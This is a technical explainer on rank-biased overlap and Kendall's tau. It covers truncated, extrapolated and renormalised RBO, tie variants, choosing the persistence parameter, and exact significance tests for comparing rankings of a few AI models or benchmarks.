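The formula for RBO needs two infinite lists, but researchers only ever have the beginning of each. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, give an example with two lists of six visible items, using p = 0.8:

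- First list: f a d c b g
- Second list: a f d g c e

They share five items. The list that starts with f also has b, and the other also has e.

| Depth | Items in both lists so far | Agreement | Weight | Agreement × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | a, f | 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 3 | a, f, d | 1 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 4 | a, f, d | 0.75 | 0.102 | 0.077 |
| 5 | a, f, d, c | 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
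| 6 | a, f, d, c, g | 0.833 | 0.066 | 0.055 |

The last column adds up to 0.485, which is the truncated RBO, calculated only down to the last visible item. It treats the agreement at every greater depth as 0, which is impossible here because the five shared items are still shared at those depths. The depths beyond 6 have a total weight of 0.8⁶ = 0.262, and we still have to decide how much of that to add.

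For the lower bound, Webber and colleagues assume that none of the unseen items match. The overlap then stays at 5 while the depth grows, so agreement falls to 5/7, 5/8 and so on. With k visible items in each list, this adds

X_k × ((1 − p)/p) × [ln(1/(1 − p)) − Σ pⁱ/i], with i running from 1 to k

which is 0.134 in the example, for a lower bound of 0.619. Chládek's contributions give the same result by a shorter route. The five shared items start to count at depths 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so they add 0.202 + 0.202 + 0.122 + 0.054 + 0.038 = 0.618, which differs from 0.619 only because of rounding.

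The upper bound assumes the best case. A simple way to compute it is to extend each list with the items that only the other one has, and assume that both lists are identical after that (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025, *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*). In the example, e comes seventh in one list and b seventh in the other. Agreement is then 1 from depth 7 onwards, so the full 0.262 is added and the upper bound is 0.747.

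The difference between the bounds, 0.128, is called the residual. It covers every score the unseen items could produce, however unlikely, but doesn't reflect noise in the visible items, so it isn't a statistical margin of error.

For a single figure, Webber and colleagues extrapolate. They assume that the agreement at the last visible depth continues for ever:

Extrapolated RBO = truncated RBO + A_k × p^k

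This gives 0.485 + 0.833 × 0.262 = 0.703. If one list is longer, the calculation first fills in the missing places of the shorter one, under the assumption that those items match at the rate seen where the shorter list ends.

As more items become visible, the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises. In the example, the bounds are 0.527 and 0.800 when only the first three items of each list are visible, and they narrow to 0.619 and 0.747 when the first six are. The extrapolated score can rise or fall. It is 0.800 after three items, because agreement at depth 3 is perfect, and 0.703 after six.

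The choice of p changes all of these figures a great deal, as the same two lists show:

| p | Lower bound | Extrapolated | Upper bound | Residual | Share of extrapolated score from unseen depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.006 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.619 | 0.703 | 0.747 | 0.128 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.541 | 0.770 | 0.859 | 0.318 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.154 | 0.827 | 0.984 | 0.830 | 95% |

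With p = 0.5, half of the weight is on first place, where the lists disagree, so the score is low. As p rises, the disagreement in first place matters less and the assumption about unseen items matters more, as Dragnev also points out. With p = 0.99, the extrapolated score depends almost entirely on the agreement at depth 6. Two RBO scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same p, and an extrapolated score from short lists with a high p can be high mainly because of the assumption about unseen items.

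The residual from unseen items is small for the long lists RBO was built for. Corsi and Urbano examined TREC search results with an average of 978 documents per list, and the average residual was essentially zero for p between 0.8 and 0.95. In simulated pairs where the shorter list had at most 25 items, the residual averaged 0.01 with p = 0.8, 0.06 with p = 0.9 and 0.20 with p = 0.95. Corsi and Urbano note that papers commonly report only the extrapolated score, without bounds. Software from Moffat and colleagues returns the lower and upper bounds instead.

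A complete ranking of five models has no unseen items, so neither the bounds nor the extrapolation fits it without some adjustment.

### Three treatments of ties

In an earlier paper on ties, Corsi and Urbano compare three ways to handle them in RBO. Suppose one list ties A and B for first place, another puts A first and B second, and the lists are identical from third place on. The three treatments can differ only at depth 1, because both lists include A and B from depth 2 onwards.

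Webber and colleagues' original treatment of ties applies when the tied items really are equal. Both items take the higher rank, so at depth 1 one list has two items and the other has one. Agreement is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in the two lists up to that depth, which here is 2 × 1/(2 + 1) = 0.667. Corsi and Urbano call this the w-variant.

Their a-variant applies when the tied items have a true order that nobody knows. It averages the agreement over every way of breaking the ties, as tau-a does. A comes first in half the orders, so agreement at depth 1 is 0.5. In longer ties, an item's weight at a given depth is the share of orders that place it at or above that depth. If three items are tied for places 4 to 6, each counts as one third of an item at depth 4 and two thirds at depth 5.

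The b-variant also takes a tie to mean an unknown order, but like tau-b it corrects for the information that ties remove. Write c for the share of tie-breaking orders that put an item in the first d places of one list, and c′ for the same share in the other list. Then

A_d = Σ cc′ / √(Σ c² × Σ c′²)

where each sum runs over all the items. In the example, this gives 0.5/√(0.5 × 1) = 0.707.

The table shows the resulting scores with p = 0.8. The last column shows how often each variant differed by more than 0.1 from ordinary RBO with ties broken at random, across 9,256 pairs of search rankings that contained ties.

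| Variant | Meaning of a tie | One list ties A and B | Both lists tie A and B | Search rankings: difference above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | The items are equal | 0.933 | 1 | 5% |
| a | The order is unknown | 0.900 | 0.900 | 2% |
| b | The order is unknown, and the score is corrected for ties | 0.941 | 1 | 5% |

Across all the values of p and both ways of breaking ties that Corsi and Urbano tried, about 4% of the differences were larger than 0.1 and about 8% were between 0.01 and 0.1. The average difference was at most 0.02, but for a few pairs of rankings the choice of treatment changed the score from 0 to 1. These cases came mostly from rankings with nearly everything tied or with ties near the top.

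They also simulated 100,000 pairs of shorter lists, with 55 items on average and about half of them tied. How ties were treated changed the RBO score by more than 0.01 in about 70% of the pairs. Because the simulation placed ties at random, this figure shows how sensitive RBO can be to ties but is not an estimate for any particular kind of ranking.

For AI models, the a-variant is usually the natural choice, since two models with the same score on 100 tasks would probably get different scores on a longer test. Corsi and Urbano's follow-up paper supports this choice but corrects the formula for the extrapolated a-variant. For lists of different lengths, the old formula did not quite equal the average over all ways of breaking the ties, and the new one does.

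They warn against the b-variant, which they had offered as a reasonable option only months before. It tends to make lists look more similar than they are, and it treats items that are tied in both lists as if they matched perfectly. In one of their examples it gives 0.869, although no way of breaking the ties would give more than 0.831. They argue that the same objections apply to tau-b, the default in SciPy and other popular software.

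An average over possible orders also doesn't show how much the score varies between them. Corsi and Urbano added ties to the two six-item lists above, tying three items in one list and two groups of items in the other. There are 72 ways to break these ties. The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores, allowing for both the ties and the unseen items, grew from 0.128 to 0.502.

The gap can affect a decision. In a case they describe, researchers had made a search system faster and wanted to know whether its results had changed. Suppose the researchers had required an RBO of at least 0.99 on each query. If they averaged over the ties and assumed the worst about unseen items, the new version would pass on 44 of 50 queries. If they also assumed the worst about the ties, it would pass on only 37.

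Chládek points out that uncertainty about unseen items shrinks as more of the list becomes visible, but uncertainty about ties remains. He estimates the distribution of possible scores because the lowest and highest may both be very unlikely.

### Choosing p in practice

Most conventions for choosing p start from the imagined reader. Corsi and Urbano use 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 because these correspond to readers who compare 5, 10 and 20 results on average. This gives the rule p = 1 − 1/d for someone interested in the top d places.

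Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) state this rule in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They compared two methods of tracing a language model's answer back to its training documents. Each method ranked 100,000 documents, and they treated the top 100 as relevant, so the rule gives p = 0.99.

They describe d as the depth up to which one cares about the ranking, but the rule still gives weight to places below d. For d = 100 (p = 0.99), the top 100 places have 63% of the depth weight and a prefix weight of 0.85. The shares are similar for other values of d. For d = 5, they are 67% and 0.86, so about a third of the depth weight lies below fifth place. A user who wants nearly all of the weight on the top d places needs a smaller p than the rule gives.

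The alternative is to choose p by how much weight it puts on the top ranks. The JavaScript package *RBO*, on npm, includes a function that calculates the weight of the first d ranks to help users choose, and its example uses p = 0.9 and ten ranks. For those values, the prefix weight is 0.86 but the depth weights sum to 0.65, so the user needs to know which one the function returns.

Software packages differ in their default value of p. The search toolkit PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)* page lists a default of 0.99, a setting for readers who go 100 places deep. According to the page, a bug in the first version with this measure made it ignore the p that users had set. The R package ldaPrototype's *Pairwise RBO Similarities* has no default, so the user has to supply a value. A Rust package on Docs.rs uses 0.8 in one example and 0.99 in another.

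A paper could report very different scores as "RBO" for the same two lists, depending on the software's default and the variant of RBO. The example for the Python package rbo, on PyPI, compares the lists 1 2 3 and 1 3 2 without setting p and gets 0.833. This is the plain average of the agreements at the three depths (1, 1/2 and 1), without shrinking weights. With p = 0.9, the same lists score 0.226 on truncated RBO and 0.955 on extrapolated RBO.

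Even the plain average gives somewhat more weight to the top of the ranking. Swapping the first two items instead, to get 2 1 3, changes the agreements to 0, 1 and 1 and lowers the average to 0.667. This is twice the drop from swapping the last two, because each swap reduces the agreement at only one depth, and one wrong item is the whole list at depth 1 but half of it at depth 2. The ldaPrototype manual correctly describes values of p near 1 as giving equal weight to each depth, but this doesn't make every place in the ranking matter equally.

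The manual for another R package, *rbo* (Schmich, 2020), wrongly states that a high p puts strong emphasis on the top-ranked items, when in fact a low p does. Someone who follows that advice and picks p = 0.95 to focus on the first few places gives the top five a prefix weight of 0.48, whereas p = 0.5 would give them 0.99.

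## What rank-biased overlap does with a complete list of five

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) averages agreement over an infinite series of depths, but a complete ranking of five models has only five. At depth 5 both lists contain all five models, so their agreement is 1 whatever the order. The depths after the fifth still have a combined weight of p⁵, which is 0.59 when p = 0.9. Researchers handle this weight in three different ways, and the results for the same two rankings can differ widely.

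### Three formulas for the same two lists

Truncated RBO stops at the last model and gives nothing for the rest:

T = Σ (1 − p)p^(d−1) × A_d, with d running from 1 to 5

If the two rankings are identical, every agreement is 1 and T is the sum of the five weights, 1 − p⁵. With p = 0.9, the highest score two rankings of five models can get is therefore 0.41.

Extrapolated RBO assumes that the last agreement continues for ever. *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement* criticises this assumption because it ignores any pattern in the visible items. In a complete ranking the last agreement is always 1, so every ordering gets the same bonus, however badly the lists disagree:

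E = T + p⁵

Renormalised RBO rescales the five weights so that they sum to 1:

R = T / (1 − p⁵)

Identical rankings score 1 on both. Substituting one formula into the other gives the conversions between them:

E = (1 − p⁵)R + p⁵ and R = (E − p⁵) / (1 − p⁵)

For complete rankings of n models, n replaces 5 throughout. With p = 0.9, the running example comes out as follows:

| Ordering compared with A B C D E | Truncated | Extrapolated | Renormalised |
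|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 0.410 | 1 | 1 |
| B A C D E (swap at the top) | 0.310 | 0.900 | 0.756 |
| A B C E D (swap at the bottom) | 0.391 | 0.982 | 0.955 |
| E D C B A (reversal) | 0.147 | 0.738 | 0.360 |

A disagreement lowers truncated and extrapolated RBO by the same amount. It lowers renormalised RBO by 1/(1 − p⁵) times as much (2.4 times when p = 0.9). As long as n and p stay the same, all three formulas put any set of comparisons in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when someone interprets the size of a score or compares it with a score from elsewhere.

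With five models and p = 0.9, a reader can sometimes tell from a score which formula a paper used. Truncated scores can't exceed 0.41, renormalised scores can't fall below 0.36, and extrapolated scores can't fall below 0.74. A score of 0.3 must therefore be truncated, and 0.5 must be renormalised. A score of 0.8 could be extrapolated, which would mean a fairly poor match, or renormalised, which would mean a fairly good one.

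*On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains* (Kriebel, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, derives the renormalised formula for lists with a known, finite number of items. Kriebel also compared a version for partly visible lists with ordinary extrapolated RBO, using 10,000 simulated pairs of rankings drawn from 1,000 items. With p = 0.9, the two differed by 0.01 on average and by 0.14 at most. Kriebel suggests that they differ partly because the finite version leaves out the depths after the last item. But after 1,000 items those depths have practically no weight, so the differences must come mainly from how the two versions fill in the unseen items.

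We can therefore learn little from the simulation about short complete lists. For five models, the difference is exactly p⁵(1 − R), which reaches 0.38 at p = 0.9 when one list reverses the other.

Renormalised RBO suits a complete ranking best, because it doesn't assume there is a sixth place. The advantage of extrapolated RBO is that much software already computes it.

### Which formula papers use

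Four recent papers all print the truncated formula, but they differ in what they tell readers about its ceiling.

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked four AI search engines the same questions every day for about six weeks and compared the sources each engine cited on consecutive days. They calculated rank-biased overlap with p = 0.9 and stopped at the end of the shorter list. They explain that identical lists of length k then score 1 − pᵏ, for example 0.41 for five items. They rejected extrapolation because their lists varied in length and they didn't want to make assumptions about sources they hadn't observed.

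Schulte and colleagues don't fully allow for the ceiling when they interpret their scores, though. In the four markets they studied, RBO averaged 0.21 to 0.26, while Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists together, averaged 0.34 to 0.42. They take the lower RBO as a sign that the order of the sources changes as well as the selection. The order may well change, but RBO would be lower than Jaccard similarity even for identical lists. Two identical lists of three sources have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and a truncated RBO of 0.27. Because the ceiling varies with the length of the lists, converting the averages into another form of RBO requires the individual lists.

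The ceiling can also change which of two results looks better. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for estimating which group of training images most influenced a generated picture. The paper tests the method separately on 10 classes of objects and 16 artistic styles, comparing its rankings with those from retraining the image generator without each group. With p = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.651 for 10 classes and 0.815 for 16 styles, but the paper reports only the ceiling for 16 styles.

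Murata and colleagues' method scored 0.423 on the classes and 0.446 on the styles, so it seems to have done slightly better on the styles. Dividing each score by the highest possible score for that test reverses the order, giving 0.65 for the classes and 0.55 for the styles. (Dividing an average works here because all the lists within each test have the same length.) Even the rescaled figures aren't strictly comparable, since the lowest possible score also depends on the number of items. Murata and colleagues compare methods on the same test, which avoids this problem.

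Ma and colleagues compared rankings of six reward models using p = 0.8, but don't mention that their score then has a maximum of 0.738. Their benchmark's score of 0.573 corresponds to 0.777 on renormalised RBO and 0.835 on extrapolated RBO, though it looks middling if readers assume the maximum is 1.

The accuracies and usefulness scores in the paper are enough to recompute this figure. The new benchmark and the usefulness ranking agree on first place, and their agreements at depths 1 to 6 are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1. The two older benchmarks both scored 0.373, exactly 0.2 lower. With six models and p = 0.8, this score is possible only if the agreements are the same except for a 0 at depth 1. So the new benchmark leads on RBO only because it puts the right reward model first. That could help someone choose a reward model, but it is a single success, and the RBO figures give no other evidence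 that the new benchmark orders the models better.

*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (Potin, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) gives the wrong maximum for rank-biased overlap. The paper compares 38 ways of ranking "patterns", small pieces of a network that help a program sort networks into two classes. It cuts the sum off at the length of the list but says that identical rankings score 1, calling 1 − p a normalising factor, which is true only of the infinite sum. The mistake hardly matters for long lists, since the maximum for 50 items with p = 0.9 is 0.995. But someone who used the formula for five models with the same p, and trusted the stated range, would conclude that two identical rankings had less than half of the possible agreement.

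### What one swap costs

Suppose two rankings are identical except that the models in places i and i + 1 have changed places. Before depth i the lists contain the same models, and from depth i + 1 onwards they do so again. Only depth i differs, where one of the i models is wrong and the agreement is (i − 1)/i instead of 1. Multiplying the loss of 1/i by the weight of that depth gives the cost of the swap in truncated or extrapolated RBO:

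(1 − p)p^(i−1) / i

At the top of the ranking, i is 1 and the cost is simply 1 − p. At the bottom of a list of five, i is 4 and the cost is (1 − p)p³/4. The table shows extrapolated RBO for these swaps and some larger changes:

| Ordering | Kendall's tau | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| A C B D E | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.955 |
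| A B D C E | 0.8 | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| A B C E D | 0.8 | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| C A B E D (legal models, partial credit) | 0.4 | 0.359 | 0.694 | 0.837 |
| B C D E A | 0.2 | 0.318 | 0.652 | 0.810 |
| E A B C D | 0.2 | 0.318 | 0.652 | 0.810 |
| A E D C B | −0.2 | 0.776 | 0.809 | 0.883 |
| E D C B A | −1 | 0.151 | 0.529 | 0.738 |

The score for the swap at the top depends heavily on p. Swapping A and B scores 0.5 with p = 0.5 and 0.9 with p = 0.9. The swap at the bottom scores about 0.98 with either value. It lowers the score most at p = 0.75, and even then by only 0.026, so the score never falls below 0.973.

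These scores are on a different scale from tau. Swapping the top two models gives an extrapolated RBO of 0.9 and a tau of 0.8, so the higher RBO does not mean closer agreement.

The formula for how much a swap lowers RBO holds only if the lists are otherwise identical. If they already differ, another swap may not lower RBO at all. Ma and colleagues ranked their six reward models by usefulness in two ways, once by the answers each one chose and once by using each one to train a language model. The two rankings differ only in the order of the fourth and fifth models. Spearman's correlation with the new benchmark was 0.257 for the first ranking and 0.371 for the second, while RBO was 0.573 for both. The swap changes which of the two models is in the top four, but the benchmark's top four includes both, so the overlap at that depth stays at three.

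### Why a reversal doesn't score zero

The first d places of two rankings of the same models must overlap if 2d is greater than the number of models. With five models, two sets of three must share at least one model and two sets of four must share at least three. The lowest possible agreements at depths 1 to 5 are therefore 0, 0, 1/3, 3/4 and 1, and a ranking and its reverse have exactly these values.

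Agreement at depth 5 accounts for most of the score when p is high. Depth 5 has a weight of (1 − p)p⁴, and extrapolation adds p⁵ for the depths after it, for a total of p⁴. With p = 0.9, two rankings of the same five models therefore get 0.656 from this term, whatever their order. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, depths 3 and 4 add another 0.082, which gives 0.738, the lowest possible score. The lowest score is 0.529 with p = 0.8 and 0.151 with p = 0.5.

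Renormalising removes the bonus for the imaginary places, but two rankings of the same five models must still overlap. The lowest possible renormalised scores are therefore 0.36, 0.30 and 0.12 for the three values of p above.

Of the 120 possible orderings, 20 share the lowest RBO score, whatever the value of p. These are the reversal and the 19 other orderings that have D and E among their first three models and neither A nor B among their first two. At each depth, their agreement is the same as the reversal's. Their tau ranges from −1 for the reversal to −0.2 for orderings such as C D E A B, in which four of the ten pairs are in the right order.

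This happens because RBO uses only the number of shared models at each depth. With five models, these numbers can form only 21 different sequences, and 27 orderings share the most common one. Two of them are B C D E A and E A B C D, so RBO gives the same score when the best model falls to last place as when the worst one jumps to first. A third is E B C D A, where the best and worst models have swapped places. Its tau is −0.4, compared with 0.2 for the other two.

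### Whether RBO is a correlation

Vigna's basic condition for a correlation index is that comparing a ranking with its reverse gives the lowest value. He objects that one can't state this condition for RBO, because RBO compares infinite lists, and an infinite list has no last item from which to start a reversal.

Webber and colleagues designed RBO for incomplete lists, such as search results. For such lists, a score of zero means that they have no items in common, and there is no complete reversal that could serve as the opposite of agreement.

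This defends the design of RBO, but not its use on five models that both lists rank in full. When both lists are complete, one can be the reverse of the other, and reversal gives the lowest score, so part of Vigna's condition holds. But the lowest score changes with p and with the number of models, and for five models, 19 other orderings share it. RBO also has no value that separates agreement from disagreement, as 0 does for tau. With p = 0.9, the lowest possible extrapolated RBO for two rankings of five models is 0.74, which could easily be mistaken for fairly good agreement.

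Vigna objects to steeply falling weights in long lists. He considers exponentially falling weights, such as RBO's, reasonable for very short lists or when only the first few items matter.

### Why a high p doesn't make the places equal

Raising p makes the weights of neighbouring depths more alike, but a high p still fails to give all five places the same importance, for two reasons.

With p = 0.99, PyTerrier's default, extrapolated RBO gives 95% of the weight to depths after the fifth, where the formula assumes perfect agreement. Swapping the top two models then gives a score of 0.990, swapping the bottom two gives 0.998, and reversing the list gives 0.971. All 120 orderings score between 0.971 and 1, so rounding to one decimal place makes every one of them look like a perfect match.

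Renormalised RBO gives weight only to the five places in the list, but as p approaches 1 it becomes the plain average of the agreement at each of the five depths, which still favours the top. Swapping the models at places i and i + 1 then lowers the score by 1/(5i), which is 0.2 for the top two places and 0.05 for the bottom two.

For any p, the swap at the top lowers rank-biased overlap 4/p³ times as much as the swap at the bottom. The ratio is 32 with p = 0.5, 7.8 with p = 0.8 and 5.5 with p = 0.9. It is always above 4, which is the ratio for AP correlation.

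For all four adjacent swaps to lower the score equally, the weights of the first four depths would have to grow in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and 4, but RBO's weights always shrink with depth. A measure with those growing weights would still differ from tau, because it would reflect the total number of places the models have moved (an older measure called Spearman's footrule) rather than the number of pairs in the wrong order. Someone who wants every pair to count equally should use tau.

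### How much depends on first place

With a low or moderate p, whether the two rankings have the same winner affects the score more than everything else combined. Comparing the highest-scoring ordering that has the wrong winner with the lowest-scoring one that has the right winner shows how large this effect is.

The best ordering with the wrong winner is B A C D E, which loses 1 − p. The worst ordering with the right winner keeps A in first place and reverses the rest, giving A E D C B. Its agreements at depths 1 to 5 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 1, so it loses

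(1 − p) × (p/2 + 2p²/3 + p³/4)

The second loss is smaller than the first when the expression in the last brackets is below 1, which is true for p up to about 0.82. For these values of p, each of the 24 orderings with the same winner as the reference scores higher than all 96 with a different winner. This holds for all three formulas because they rank the orderings identically.

The rule p = 1 − 1/d gives p = 0.8 for a list of five, which is just inside this range. With this value, an ordering with the right winner has an extrapolated RBO of at least 0.809, and one with the wrong winner has at most 0.8. Anyone who knows the formula and p can therefore tell from the score alone whether the two lists have the same winner. The gap is much wider with p = 0.5, where no ordering scores between 0.5 and 0.776.

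A slightly higher p changes little. With p = 0.9, B A C D E scores 0.900 and overtakes four orderings that have the right winner, including A E D C B at 0.883. None of the other 95 orderings with the wrong winner outscores any ordering with the right one.

The limit is lower for longer lists, because the rankings can disagree more after first place. It is about 0.74 for six models and approaches 0.61 as the list grows.

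Giving first place this much priority suits someone who will use only the top model, because A E D C B still has the right model first. It doesn't suit someone checking whether a benchmark orders models correctly. A E D C B has six pairs in the wrong order and B A C D E has only one, yet RBO with p = 0.8 is slightly higher for A E D C B (0.809) than for B A C D E (0.800). Tau is −0.2 for A E D C B and 0.8 for B A C D E.

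## How much agreement chance alone produces among five models

Tau and rank-biased overlap (RBO) describe how alike two rankings are, but two unrelated rankings of five models can also look alike by luck. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, dealt with this by correlating a given ranking with every possible ranking, which shows how often each value of tau occurs. Five models have only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orderings, so the p-values can be exact. (The p in "p-value" has nothing to do with p, the persistence parameter of RBO.)

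### The 120 orderings

The counts can be built up one model at a time. Inserting E, the worst model, at the bottom of any ordering of A, B, C and D adds no discordant pairs, and each place further up adds one, to a maximum of four. An ordering of five models with two discordant pairs therefore comes from an ordering of four models with two, one or none. There are 5, 3 and 1 of those, respectively, which makes 9 in total. OEIS's *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the counts for rankings of other lengths.

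| Discordant pairs | Kendall's tau | Orderings | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.117 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.242 | 0.483 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.408 | 0.817 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 | 0.592 | 1 |

The counts for 6 to 10 discordant pairs mirror those for 4 to 0: 20, 15, 9, 4 and 1. The one-sided p-value is the share of orderings with a tau at least as high as the one observed. The two-sided p-value also counts orderings that disagree with the reference at least as strongly, so it is twice the one-sided value.

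With five models, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level is significant only if the two rankings match perfectly or one is the exact reverse of the other, which is evidence of disagreement. If the rankings differ by one swap of adjacent models, the p-value is 10/120 = 0.083, which is not significant. In a one-sided test for agreement, the p-value for the same swap is 5/120 = 0.042, which is significant.

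A one-sided test is reasonable for two benchmarks of the same ability, provided the researcher decided beforehand that only positive agreement would count. But SciPy's *kendalltau* function runs a two-sided test by default. A paper that reports a p-value for five models needs to mention which test it used, because that choice determines whether two rankings that differ by a single swap count as significantly correlated.

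With five models, the two-sided p-value cannot fall between 0.017 and 0.083, so a nominal 5% test is actually a 1.7% test and is very likely to miss real agreement. The two rankings of the legal research models have a tau of 0.4 and a two-sided p-value of 0.48. It would be wrong to conclude that they are unrelated, because both come from marking the same answers.

Adding or removing one model makes a large difference. Four models have 24 orderings, so even a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/24 = 0.083, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. Six models have 720 orderings, so two rankings that differ by one swap of neighboring models have a two-sided p-value of 12/720 = 0.017, the same as a perfect match between rankings of five. The table shows how much disagreement a two-sided 5% test allows. University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient*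 lists the values of tau in its 2.5% column, because its table is one-sided.

| Models | Possible orderings | Lowest tau that passes | Discordant pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | none | none |
| 5 | 120 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.867 | 1 of 15 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.714 | 3 of 21 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.643 | 5 of 28 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 0.455 | 18 of 66 |

Adding two or three models to a comparison of five makes it much easier to distinguish real agreement from chance. With eight models, two rankings can disagree about five of the 28 pairs and still pass the significance test.

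### Why not to use the normal approximation

For long lists, software usually replaces the exact count with a normal (bell-shaped) curve that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)). For five models the variance is 1/6, so the standard deviation is 0.408. A tau of 0.8 is 1.96 standard deviations from zero, almost exactly the 5% cut-off.

| Models | Discordant pairs | Exact two-sided p-value | Normal approximation |
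|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.233 | 0.142 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.039 |

The approximation is too small in every row, and for four models it makes a result look significant when it can't be. The error comes from using a smooth curve for tau, which can take only certain values, spaced 0.2 apart for five models.

Some authors suggest a continuity correction, which moves tau toward zero by half the gap between adjacent possible values before using the normal curve. With five models, this gives a probability of 0.086 for one swap, which is close to the exact value, but 0.027 for a perfect match, which is well above the exact value. Laurencelle (2022), in *Le tau de Kendall et deux variantes pour mesurer la cohérence*, considers the normal approximation somewhat deficient for lists of up to about 100 items, especially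 for extreme values of tau.

Statistical software often avoids the problem, but not when there are ties. According to R Documentation's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*, R computes exact p-values by default for fewer than 50 untied items and otherwise uses the approximation. The documentation's example compares two measures of the quality of nine lots of canned tuna. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.060 and the approximate one is 0.048, so only the approximate result is significant at the 5% level.

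SciPy's *Kendall’s tau test* page gives an example with ties, using measurements from seven human livers. The `kendalltau` function returns a p-value of 0.091, while a permutation test, which goes through every possible pairing of the measurements, gives 0.122. The page recommends the permutation test for small samples with ties.

With five models, an exact p-value is easy to compute even when there are ties. Suppose one benchmark ties A and B and otherwise matches a reference without ties. The tied ranking has 60 distinct arrangements, and only one of them agrees this well with the reference. The exact p-value is therefore 1/60 = 0.017 one-sided and 0.033 two-sided, while the normal approximation gives 0.023 two-sided.

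### What "very high agreement" means for five models

Papers often describe values of tau in words. In *From "Help" to Helpful*, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) had eleven language models write short subject lines for emails to a counselling service. Five counsellors and four AI judges then ranked the results. For eleven models, Steigerwald and Albrecht call a tau of 0.80 or more "very high agreement", 0.60 to 0.80 good, 0.40 to 0.60 moderate and anything below 0.40 low.

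They tie these labels to eleven models, and the exact counts show why nobody should reuse them for five:

| Label | Tau | Chance of reaching it with eleven models | Chance of reaching it with five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.80 or more | 0.007% | 4.2% |
| Good or better | 0.60 or more | 0.5% | 11.7% |
| Moderate or better | 0.40 or more | 4.3% | 24.2% |

Two unrelated rankings of eleven models reach "very high agreement" once in 15,120 comparisons. With five models, this happens once in 24, about as often as unrelated rankings of eleven reach "moderate" agreement. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs agree, so the label fairly describes the two lists, but it misleads readers who take it as a measure of how strong the evidence is.

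### The chance level of RBO

Tau averages zero over all 120 orderings of five models. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) proves this by pairing each ordering with its reverse, which has the opposite tau. RBO has no such symmetry, and its average is well above zero.

To find the average, shuffle one of two complete lists of n models. Each model in the reference's top d has a d/n chance of landing in the top d of the shuffled list, so the average agreement at depth d is d/n. It rises by 1/n at each depth from 1 to n. The rise at depth d counts at that depth and at every later one, and those depths have a combined weight of p^(d−1). Adding up the rises gives the chance level of extrapolated RBO:

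Chance level = (1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1))/n = (1 − pⁿ)/(n(1 − p))

For five models this is 0.39 with p = 0.5, 0.67 with p = 0.8 and 0.82 with p = 0.9. With p = 0.99 it is 0.98. Subtracting p⁵ gives the chance level of truncated RBO, and dividing the result by 1 − p⁵ gives that of renormalised RBO:

| p | Truncated | Extrapolated | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.356 | 0.388 | 0.368 |
| 0.8 | 0.345 | 0.672 | 0.513 |
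| 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.819 | 0.558 |

A score that isn't corrected for chance can be misleading. The two rankings of the legal models, for example, have an extrapolated RBO of 0.837 with p = 0.9, which sounds like strong agreement but is barely above 0.819, the average for random shuffles.

The chance level is high because both lists contain the same few models. In simulations for Dragnev's bachelor's thesis, two unrelated lists of five items drawn from a collection of 1,000 had an average RBO of only 0.0034 with p = 0.8.

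The formula above explains this result. If each list shows k items from a shared collection of M, the average agreement at depth d is d/M, and the chance level becomes (1 − pᵏ)/(M(1 − p)). For k = 5, M = 1,000 and p = 0.8, this is 0.00336. For two complete rankings of five models, M is only 5, so the chance level is 200 times as high.

Independent rankings of five models have an average RBO far above 0. *Unsupervised Word Polysemy Quantification with Multiresolution Grids of Contextual Embeddings* (2020) describes an RBO of 0 as meaning that two rankings are independent, which is nearly right for very long lists but wrong for lists this short.

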